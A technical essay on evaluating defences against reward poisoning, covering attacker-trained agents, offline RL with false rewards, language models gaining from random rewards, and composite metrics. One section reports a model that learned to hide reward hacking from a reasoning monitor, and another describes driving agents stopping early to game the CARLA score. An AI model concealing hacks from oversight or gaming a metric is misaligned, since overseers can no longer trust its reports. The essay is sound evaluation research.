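*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* includes stronger attackers in training. It starts from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a neural network that predicts the best next action from a record of recent states, actions and rewards. DPT trains on many related tasks and adapts to a new one in context, so an attacker who corrupts the recorded rewards can make it adapt incorrectly.

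The defended version, AT-DPT, trains on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent works on each task for a full episode. At every step there is a fixed chance, 40% in the main tests, that it sees the attacker's reward instead of the true one.
2. Each attacker sees the true rewards and adjusts its changes to lower the agent's true return. It pays a penalty if the changes exceed its budget.
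3. The agent trains to predict the best action from the corrupted record. An oracle, which knows the task, supplies the right answer.

The attackers then face the improved agent in the next round.

The main test is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among five options, or arms. Each arm gives a random reward around its own average, which lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can add a fixed amount to each arm's reward, with a budget of 3 for the combined size of the five amounts. If it uses the whole budget to lower an arm that averages 0.9, that arm gives about −2.1 on 40% of tries, and its observed average drops to −0.3. A learner that relies on plain averages will then avoid the best arm, but one with experience of similar tasks could discount −2.1 as implausible, which is roughly how the paper explains AT-DPT's advantage.

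The table shows each learner's regret, which is the true reward it lost over 500 steps compared with always choosing the best arm. Choosing arms at random would lose about 167. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit method, and crUCB discards extreme rewards to tolerate corruption.

| Learner | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Attacker trained against DPT | Attacker trained against Thompson sampling | Random attack | No attack |
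|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.8 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 97.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 86.0 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Against trained attackers, AT-DPT loses less than half as much as any other learner. Under the random attack, which adds arbitrary amounts within the same budget, it performs worst. An evaluator who used only the random attack would conclude that the defence was useless. A weak attack can therefore make a good defence look bad, as well as make a bad one look good.

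The random attack also did more damage to AT-DPT than the attackers trained against it. AT-DPT's worst case is therefore at least 38.7, higher than the 24.2 in the first column. Thompson sampling also lost more to the attacker trained against AT-DPT than to the one trained against Thompson sampling.

In other tasks, it matters far more whether the attacker was trained against the agent being tested. The paper also tested the agents on a 5-by-5 grid with two goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. Under the attacker trained against AT-DPT, the undefended DPT earned a true return of 216.1, not far below AT-DPT's 242.2. Under the attacker trained against DPT, DPT earned only 143.5, while AT-DPT earned 267.5.

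#### An attacker that responds to the agent

The attackers in the table choose their changes before the episode begins. The paper also reports results for an adaptive attacker, a second transformer trained to adjust its changes during the episode based on the agent's actions and true rewards so far. The results below again show regret in the bandit problem, with attackers trained against AT-DPT.

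| Learner | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained against fixed attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |
| DPT | 61.6 | 97.9 | 12.1 |
| crUCB | 88.4 | 85.1 | 15.8 |

The version of AT-DPT trained only against fixed attackers loses nearly all its advantage when the attacker adapts. Its regret is 88.1 ± 20, so it is statistically indistinguishable from the undefended DPT. Every defence relies on some assumption about how an attacker will alter the rewards. An attacker who knows the defence can look for changes that break this assumption, and a test without such an attacker does not check whether the assumption holds.

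Training against adaptive attackers lowers the regret to 37.1 but raises regret under the fixed attacker by two thirds. The paper calls this increase quite small, which seems to understate it.

The tests have other limits. Each attacker came from a training run with a different random seed, so it had adapted to a similar agent rather than the one it faced. Training also requires an oracle that supplies the best action. When the oracle gave the second-best arm 30% of the time, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. On the grid, the defence lowered the return without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4. The attackers corrupt only what the agent reads, while the oracle's answers stay correct throughout training. The results therefore provide little evidence about how robust an agent is when an attacker poisons its training rewards.

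To check that a good score isn't due to weak attacks, an evaluator can first run each attack on an undefended agent. If the attack doesn't harm that agent, it can't be used to tell a good defence from a bad one. The evaluator can then freeze the finished, defended agent, train a new attacker against it, and report the worst result from all the attackers tried.

### Offline agents that do well with the wrong rewards

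An offline agent cannot try an action to see what happens, so most offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that lead away from the recorded states and actions. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this pessimism can produce good policies even when the rewards are nonsense.

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" replaced every reward in standard logs with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On several Hopper logs, agents trained on these false rewards with ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, often earned a higher true return than the recorded behaviour or a policy trained to copy it. Some also beat agents trained on the true rewards. The agents trained on false rewards also stayed upright for longer. Random rewards favour long episodes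 because each extra step adds 0.5 on average, so the results with zero and negated rewards are more convincing evidence that an agent can score well without correct rewards.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and illustrate it with a small grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches lava, and it runs until the time limit if the agent reaches neither. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the successful recordings are the longest.

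The offline algorithm in this example starts its value estimates at the lowest possible level and penalises each action in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. When a recording ends early, there is no data beyond that point, so the estimates there stay at the lowest level. Heading for the key avoids this, and the algorithm learned to do so from all three wrong rewards, while a policy that copied the recordings failed.

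#### When the effect occurs

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi V_{\hat r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}(\pi) \le 0,$$

where r̂ is the observed reward and the cost c is 1 for any state and action missing from the log, and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the constrained problem in safe reinforcement learning, except that the violation is leaving the log. The observed reward can only influence which of the remaining policies the agent chooses. If all of those are good, a poisoned reward does little damage.

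Their main theorem guarantees a nearly optimal true return under three main conditions:

- The log covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The log has a positive bias. Among policies that stay within the log, any that is nearly the best under the wrong reward is also nearly the best under the true one.

The remaining loss shrinks as the log grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A log recorded entirely from the best policy meets it for any reward, because staying within the log means following that policy. A log of mediocre behaviour can also meet it if longer recordings tend to be better, as in the grid.

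Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms to see where the effect occurs. The main results were as follows.

| Log | Pattern in the log | Agents trained on wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2d, single mediocre policy | Longer episodes have higher returns | The most pessimistic algorithms generally did well |
| Walker2d and HalfCheetah, expert policy | All behaviour is nearly optimal | All five algorithms matched the expert |
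| Hopper and Walker2d, mixture of policies | Many different ways to stay upright | Generally worse than with true rewards |
| HalfCheetah, other policies | Every episode lasts 1,000 steps | At best similar to the recorded behaviour in most cases |
| Meta-World, 15 tasks for a robot arm | Failed attempts time out, successful ones end at the goal | The most pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat copying |

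The result depends on the algorithm as well as the log. CQL, a popular offline method, failed almost completely with the wrong rewards on every Walker2d log except the expert one.

For the Hopper and Walker2d runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the log entries in which the robot falls and the episode ends, which makes these experiments less relevant to poisoning. With those entries present, and a penalty at every step, an agent could learn to fall to avoid further penalties. An attacker who negated the rewards in an unedited log might therefore do more damage than these experiments suggest.

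#### Measuring the bias of a log

Li and colleagues propose to measure a log's bias by training on the three wrong rewards and taking the worst true return:

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}}.$$

J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If J* is 100 and the three agents earn 90, 85 and 80, the score is 100/(100 − 80) = 5. If the worst agent earns nothing, the score is 1, and if all three match the best return, it is infinite. With ATAC, the score was infinite for the expert logs of Hopper and Walker2d.

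A high score applies only to the algorithm that produced it and to these three rewards. A targeted attacker could design a fourth reward that favours a particular bad behaviour in the log. The score does not bound what such an attacker could do, as a certificate would.

A log with a strong positive bias can still protect a pessimistic agent, which may learn a good policy despite poisoned rewards. But this protection depends on the log and could disappear with a more varied one. Li and colleagues also warn that when a log is biased towards bad behaviour, even the correct rewards may not produce a good policy.

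Good rule compliance can also come from the training data. In a preliminary test on a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues deleted all recorded steps that broke a rule and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. Although their training did not include the rules themselves, these agents generally broke few of them, except in tasks that required driving in circles.

An evaluator can measure how much the log contributes to a score by training the ordinary algorithm on the same log with every reward set to zero. Suppose a defended agent earns 80 points out of 100 after an attack. If the zero-reward agent earns 78, the defended agent's score is little evidence that its defence recovered anything from the poisoned rewards. If the zero-reward agent earns 10, the defence accounts for more of the score.

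### Language models that improve on random rewards

If a coin flip decides whether each answer passes, the reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so J is zero. Rad and colleagues trained a model this way, and it gained only 0.6 percentage points.

Shao and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Judged by that score alone, training with random rewards would seem to keep almost three quarters of the normal benefit.

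The effect did not transfer well. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers disagree about the cause.

#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a typical limit of 20%, an update can raise a probability of 0.5 by 0.1, but a probability of 0.01 by only 0.002. Random rewards push the model in every direction, but clipping could leave a small net push towards what it already tends to write, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

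Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give good reasons to doubt that clipping explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. In their runs, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed. The model also often improved with clipping turned off.

#### Contamination

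The second explanation is that the model's original training data included the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked how often they completed the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
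| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which it probably could not have solved without having memorized the missing text. It could not complete the newer problems, which fits the weak gains on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 result does not reflect a general tolerance of bad rewards.

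The untrained Qwen model does much worse when questions arrive in the standard chat format, which it had never been trained to use. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement during training only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without that format. An evaluator who measured the starting model only in the chat format would therefore overstate the benefit of any reward.

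Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen. After training with wrong rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole, as if it had become better at recalling answers and worse at reading questions. They could raise or lower its performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain units in its middle layers. On LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorisation, accuracy rose slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suspect the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

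#### Strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are already right. Suppose the model writes G answers to a question and n of them are correct. Compared with correct rewards, random ones cost the correct answers an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in credit. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this is exactly the credit that correct rewards would have given them, so on average random rewards give correct answers no advantage at any level of ability. The formula helps explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less in training. It does not explain why they should rise.

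Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved when trained on random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. Contamination therefore does not seem to be enough to produce the effect. It is less clear whether contamination is necessary, since they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of it on MATH-500.

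#### Evidence from autumn 2026

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked answers by using newly generated arithmetic problems. They took saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from different points in its original training and trained each one for 500 steps with correct or random rewards.

| Point in original training | Accuracy at the start | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
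|---|---|---|---|
| Early (34 billion tokens) | – | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of general training (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion more tokens of selected data | 13.5% | – | 26.8 points |

The last gain cannot come from memorised answers to these problems, and it does not depend only on which answers happened to receive a reward. When Mao and colleagues gave the two later copies the same answers and the same random rewards, the last copy gained more on average. In one comparison, it gained 13.7 points and the other copy gained 2.9.

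Another experiment replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. A reminder of the kind of task was apparently enough to bring out some of the ability the model already had.

These gains were erratic. The mean gain of 26.8 points came from eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies had a mean gain above 10 points. The 68.5% figure is also the best of 32 runs, and the best of many erratic runs will look impressive even if the average barely changes.

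Starting accuracy poorly predicted how accurate a copy could become with training. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. Contamination and the chat format probably explain much of the original result on MATH-500, but results from Mao and colleagues suggest that neither is always necessary. An evaluator of poisoning does not need to know the cause, because a model that improves when its rewards are coin flips did not improve by learning from information in those rewards.

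### The control experiments

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unpoisoned run | The score that training reaches without an attack |
| Wrong-reward run | The score that training reaches without useful rewards |
| Untrained starting model, in several prompt formats | The ability present before training |
| Fresh test set | Performance that cannot come from memorised answers |
| Several attackers, including one trained against the finished defence | Whether the first attack was too weak |

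The unpoisoned and wrong-reward runs together set a scale for the poisoned agent's score m:

$$\text{benefit kept} = \frac{m_{\text{poisoned}} - m_{\text{wrong}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points, but random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only 7.7 points of the gain came from the rewards being correct. If poisoned training raised accuracy by 25 points, the model would have kept 3.6 of those 7.7 points, or 47%. Dividing 25 by 29.1 would give 86%, which overstates robustness because it includes the gain that random rewards also produce. If the unpoisoned and wrong-reward runs score about the same, the test cannot measure robustness to reward poisoning, because the score barely depends on whether the rewards are correct.

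The best choice of wrong reward depends on the method. Zero rewards suit offline learning. Group relative policy optimisation learns nothing when every answer receives zero, so random rewards work better there. Negated rewards are a poor baseline because training on them can actively harm the agent, which would lower m_wrong and make the poisoned agent look better than it is.

A run with wrong rewards can also confirm that a model is robust. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, so that the rewards carried no information on average, the model failed to learn. The success at 40% therefore seems to have depended on the information that remained in the rewards rather than on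 contamination. It did not extend to Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when they flipped 30%.

Testing more than one family of models is therefore worthwhile, but few studies leave Qwen out. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 used one from the Qwen family.

Running the full set of controls takes 50 training runs if an evaluator trains a defended and an undefended agent five times each in five conditions (three attacks, no poisoning, and wrong rewards). An evaluator with little computing power can begin by testing the starting model and using fresh problems, since neither requires extra training.

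## What a single score hides

Most readers want a single number, but a full set of controls can take 50 training runs, and with six measures per run the evaluator has 300 numbers to report.

An aggregate score can combine different measures of the same agent, such as task success and rule compliance, or one measure across several training runs. Combining different measures requires someone to decide how much task success makes up for a rule violation. Averaging one measure across runs avoids that decision, but a good average can include a few runs that failed completely.

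### Adding success to compliance

The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

$$S = w \times \text{success} + (1-w) \times \text{compliance},$$

where success is the task success rate, compliance is the share of episodes without a violation, and the weight w lies between 0 and 1.

On the small grid from earlier sections, the unpoisoned agent scores 1 at any weight. Attack A (the bonus at the forbidden cell) produces an agent that reaches the goal and breaks the rule in every episode, so it scores w. Attack B (the flipped goal reward) produces an agent that waits until time runs out. It never succeeds and never breaks the rule, so it scores 1 − w.

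Both poisoned agents score 0.5 at equal weights, although they fail in opposite ways. At w = 0.6, attack A's agent scores 0.6 and the other agent scores 0.4. At w = 0.4 the scores are reversed, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

True return also depends on a choice of weights, which the designers have already made. On the grid, they set the penalty for entering the forbidden cell at 8, so attack A's agent (−2) ranks above attack B's (−12), even though attack A's agent breaks the rule every time. If the penalty were more than 18, the ranking would reverse. The designers may have picked 8 because it made training work, without meaning it as a judgement of how bad a violation is.

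Moradi, Alidoost Nia and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework for Security Enhancement in Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that a single metric can hide trade-offs between safety and security. They train their own driving agent on a weighted sum of a safety reward and a security reward. This does not necessarily conflict with their warning, since people reading the test results can still look at safety and security separately, even though the learning algorithm needs one number to maximise.

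The weights don't affect which of two agents ranks higher when one is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance. The unpoisoned grid agent dominates both poisoned ones, so it ranks first for any weight w strictly between 0 and 1. Neither poisoned agent dominates the other, so their order depends on w.

### Products, minimums and pass marks

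Multiplying success by compliance, or taking the lower of the two, gives both poisoned agents a score of 0. With either rule, a perfect result on one measure cannot make up for total failure on the other. But both agents then get the same score as one that enters the forbidden cell and never reaches the goal.

With less extreme results, the choice of rule can decide the winner. Three imaginary agents show how:

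| Agent | Success | Compliance | Equal-weight average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 60% | **0.80** | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Y | 90% | 68% | 0.79 | **0.612** | 0.68 |
| Z | 78% | 78% | 0.78 | 0.608 | **0.78** |

Each rule produces a different winner. If the task requires at least 75% success and 95% compliance, none of the three agents is acceptable. Of the methods here, only separate pass marks show this. They also show that compliance needs fixing, because all three agents fail on it.

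A product also depends on whether the evaluator multiplies before or after averaging. Suppose two agents each have 50% success and 50% compliance. The first succeeds legally in half its episodes, and fails and breaks the rule in the other half. The second breaks the rule every time it succeeds, and does nothing in the remaining episodes. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.25 for both agents. Multiplying within each episode and then averaging gives 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. This average of per-episode products is the share of episodes with a legal success, which is worth reporting separately.

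### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving agents, which it ranks by a product. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score on a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

n_j is the number of infractions of type j. The coefficient c_j is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The overall score is the average over all routes.

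A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian gets a driving score of 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without any infraction. The equal-weight sum likewise fails to distinguish the two poisoned agents on the grid.

#### How stopping early raised the score

This formula replaced one that participants had learned to exploit. The old formula, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplies the penalties together, with a factor of 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle hit, and milder factors for lesser infractions. The two formulas treat a single infraction almost identically, but under the old one each further infraction cuts the remaining score by the same proportion.

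Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the consequence. Let I be the factor by which an agent's infractions multiply its score per kilometre. If it drives a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, its expected score is about

$$100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

The score rises in proportion to the distance completed, but the penalty shrinks it exponentially, by a factor of I per kilometre, so the score peaks after 1/ln(1/I) kilometres and then falls. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own agent, TransFuser++, which puts the peak at 1.18 km on routes about ten kilometres long. Finishing a route of that length would maximize the score only if the agent kept I above 0.907.

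They then made the agent stop on purpose after 1 to 1.5 km (the paper gives both distances). The results in a town the agent had not seen in training were as follows.

| | Route completed | Mean penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Agent stops early | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

The score more than tripled while the distance driven fell by almost four fifths. Reporting completion and penalties separately would have made this obvious. The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. If CARLA multiplied the average completion by the average penalty instead of averaging their products, stopping early would lower the score from about 5.0 to about 3.7.

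*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) gives the highest score under version 2.0 as 6.8 out of 100. Zimmerlin and colleagues note that none of the good submissions completed more than 18.1% of the routes on average, and infer that all of them stopped early, deliberately or otherwise. Some may have got stuck, but when CARLA's organisers announced version 2.1 for March 2025, they wrote that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish.

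None of these agents had poisoned rewards. But an attack could cause the same behaviour, and the old driving score would then have shown the damage as a 2.65-point improvement.

#### What the repaired formulas reward

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different fix, a normalised score that multiplies route completion by I, the penalty factor per kilometre. We can compare the three formulas using a car that hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10 km route.

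| Distance driven | Collisions | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2 km | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 5 km | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 30 |
| 10 km | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 60 |

Under version 2.0, the car scores highest by stopping after about 2 km. Both repairs remove that incentive when infractions occur at a steady rate, but they do it by scoring a car with ten collisions higher than one with five. The same happens under version 2.1 if the car hits a pedestrian every kilometre. Hitting five pedestrians in 5 km scores 8.3, and hitting ten in 10 km scores 9.1.

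Stopping can still raise the expected score under version 2.1 if the danger lies near the end of the route. A car that stops at 90% without an infraction scores 90, provided the stop itself attracts no penalty, as the published rules seem to allow. If it drives on and hits a pedestrian, it scores 50. Driving on gives the higher expected score as long as the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 20%, a threshold that follows from the formula but that few people would choose if asked directly.

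How much a car can gain by stopping early depends on route length. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses the normalised score on CARLA's long validation routes and the official score on shorter ones. The Longest6 v2 benchmark still multiplies its penalties, as *BLUE* (2026) describes, but its routes are only 1 to 2 km long. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre would maximise its score by stopping after 1.96 km, so on these routes it would gain almost nothing by stopping early. Longest6 v2 also reports completion and infractions separately, so a reader can see which caused a low score.

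Even on short routes, a composite score can hide a specific weakness. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres each, Zimmerlin and colleagues' agent had a driving score of 84.2, compared with 64.2 for the best earlier agent. But in situations where the car had to give way, their agent succeeded 40% of the time and the earlier one 50%. One likely reason is that their agent had no rear camera and could not recognise an emergency vehicle coming up behind it.

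### Why one reliability score leaves out safety

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models as agents on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Their twelve metrics cover four areas:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
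- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks constraints and how much harm follows

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare and averaging would hide them, just as a mean return hides a rare triggered failure. They treat any decline in safety as breaching a hard constraint.

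Their formula for the safety score shows why this is sensible:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

An agent that causes catastrophic harm (severity 1) in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If it scores 0.80 in each of the other three areas, its overall reliability is 0.80. Including safety as a fourth equal part would raise that to 0.85, even though the catastrophic harm is the agent's worst property.

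Taking safety out of the total solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average too. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, and those two figures distinguish the agents.

A poisoning attack can raise an agent's consistency score while making the agent worse. For each task, the part of the score that measures outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds and also if it always fails. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task scores 0.36, and an attack that made it fail every time would raise the score to 1. This happens because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability independently of ability. They studied ordinary variation and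 faults, not attacks. A poisoning study that used their score would also need to report task success.

### When two indicators of one problem disagree

Success and compliance can diverge because they measure different things, but two indicators of the same problem can also diverge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut.

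According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

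Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Averaging the two changes would have given a fall of 17.5%, but if the solutions are the better guide to what the model did, the problem grew.

Word frequency was a poor measure even of how often the model admitted to hacking. If there were 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 of them. With 26% more hacks at the end, and 36.4% of them silent, it would have mentioned about 80 of 126. The number of admitted hacks would then have fallen by about 10%, while the frequency of telltale words fell by 61%. The model may have written fewer of these words per hack, or used fewer of them in honest solutions.

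In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning, which supports the view that the penalty taught the model not to mention hacking. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Nobody attacked the run, but the model trained on a penalty its designers had not intended, which is the same kind of change to the reward that poisoning makes.

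### Averages across training runs

Suppose an evaluator trains 20 agents under the same attack with different random seeds. Eighteen score 100 and two score 0. The mean is 90, but the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, is 100.

A tail average does the opposite and keeps only the worst results. With n scores sorted from lowest to highest, the average of the worst share α is

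$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n.$$

For the worst 20% of these runs, k is 4 and the tail average is (0 + 0 + 100 + 100)/4 = 50. The table compares this erratic method with a steady one whose 20 agents all score 90. The intervals come from the bootstrap, which draws 20 results at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, recalculates the summary, and does this many times.

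| Summary | Erratic method | 95% interval | Steady method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 100 to 100 | 90 |
| Mean | 90 | 75 to 100 | 90 |
| Mean of worst 20% | 50 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| Worst run | 0 | – | 90 |

The erratic method wins on the interquartile mean, the two methods tie on the mean, and the steady method wins easily on the other two summaries.

The interval around the interquartile mean has zero width because the mean changes only if at least six of the 20 resampled results are zeros, which happens about 1% of the time. Adding a confidence interval therefore does not fix a summary that leaves out the failures. The tail average's interval, by contrast, covers the whole scale, because two bad runs are little evidence of how often bad runs occur.

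#### Choosing a summary

The mean suits someone who will use every agent that training produces. If a company trains a separate vacuum cleaner for each of 1,000 flats, and one in ten is useless and scores 0 while the rest score 100, the mean score is 90. A customer who owns one of them cares more about the 10% chance of getting a useless machine.

The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance when outliers would otherwise dominate, for example between two learning algorithms in normal conditions. It is a bad choice for the headline result of an attack, because the two runs that scored zero may be the ones in which the attack worked. With 20 runs, the interquartile mean leaves out the five lowest scores, so it can stay the same even if the attack worked in five runs. If the evaluator suspects that a software fault caused the zeros, the remedy is to check and repeat those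 runs.

A tail average or the worst run suits cases where one bad agent can do serious harm. The worst run is hard to compare across studies because it tends to get worse as the number of runs grows. If one run in ten fails, a study with five runs has a 59% chance of seeing no failure, and a study with 20 runs has a 12% chance. A study needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Tests of several attacks described in earlier sections used three to ten runs per setting, so they could easily have missed failures of this frequency.

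Reporting the best run can also make sense. A developer who trains 20 agents and deploys only the best one is unaffected by the two failures, provided that the developer uses an untampered reward to choose it.

#### Runs and episodes are different samples

If the evaluator tests each of the 20 agents in 100 episodes, the two failed agents account for 200 failures in 2,000 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives a failure rate of 10% with a 95% interval of about 9% to 11%. But the failures come from two training runs out of 20, and the 95% interval for that proportion is about 3% to 30%. The wider interval is the right one for predicting whether another trained agent will fail.

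Published intervals and small differences need the same care. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and drew error bars extending one standard error on either side of the mean. Under the usual assumptions, such bars contain the true value only about two thirds of the time, and a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that TransFuser++ scored 5.2 on the CARLA leaderboard before they filtered its training data and 5.6 after. They also report that identical agents differed by more than one point between submissions, so the gain could be chance. They recommend testing with several seeds before drawing strong conclusions.

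### The case for a single score

Rabanser and colleagues report 360 results, from twelve metrics for 15 models on two benchmarks. Their overall score let them show in one chart that reliability had improved only slightly during 24 months of new models, which would be hard to see in a table of 360 numbers. Only the separate metrics showed that recent models were better at judging how likely they were to succeed overall, but that on one benchmark some had become worse at telling their successes from their failures.

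Defenders of aggregate scores can also argue that choosing between agents requires weights anyway. Someone who deploys agent X instead of agent Z has decided that the extra success is worth the extra violations, even if they never wrote down a number, and publishing the weight at least lets others criticize it.

A score fixed in advance also makes it harder for developers to pick favourable measures. Suppose a defence has no effect, and its developers test it on twelve independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%, and developers who are free to choose which results to publish could report only the improvements.

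This last argument supports choosing the measures in advance more than it supports combining them into one score. A developer who can choose the formula after seeing the results has just as much freedom to report selectively. Agents X, Y and Z, for example, each win under one of three reasonable rules. A list of separate measures, fixed beforehand and reported in full, prevents selective reporting equally well and keeps the failures visible.

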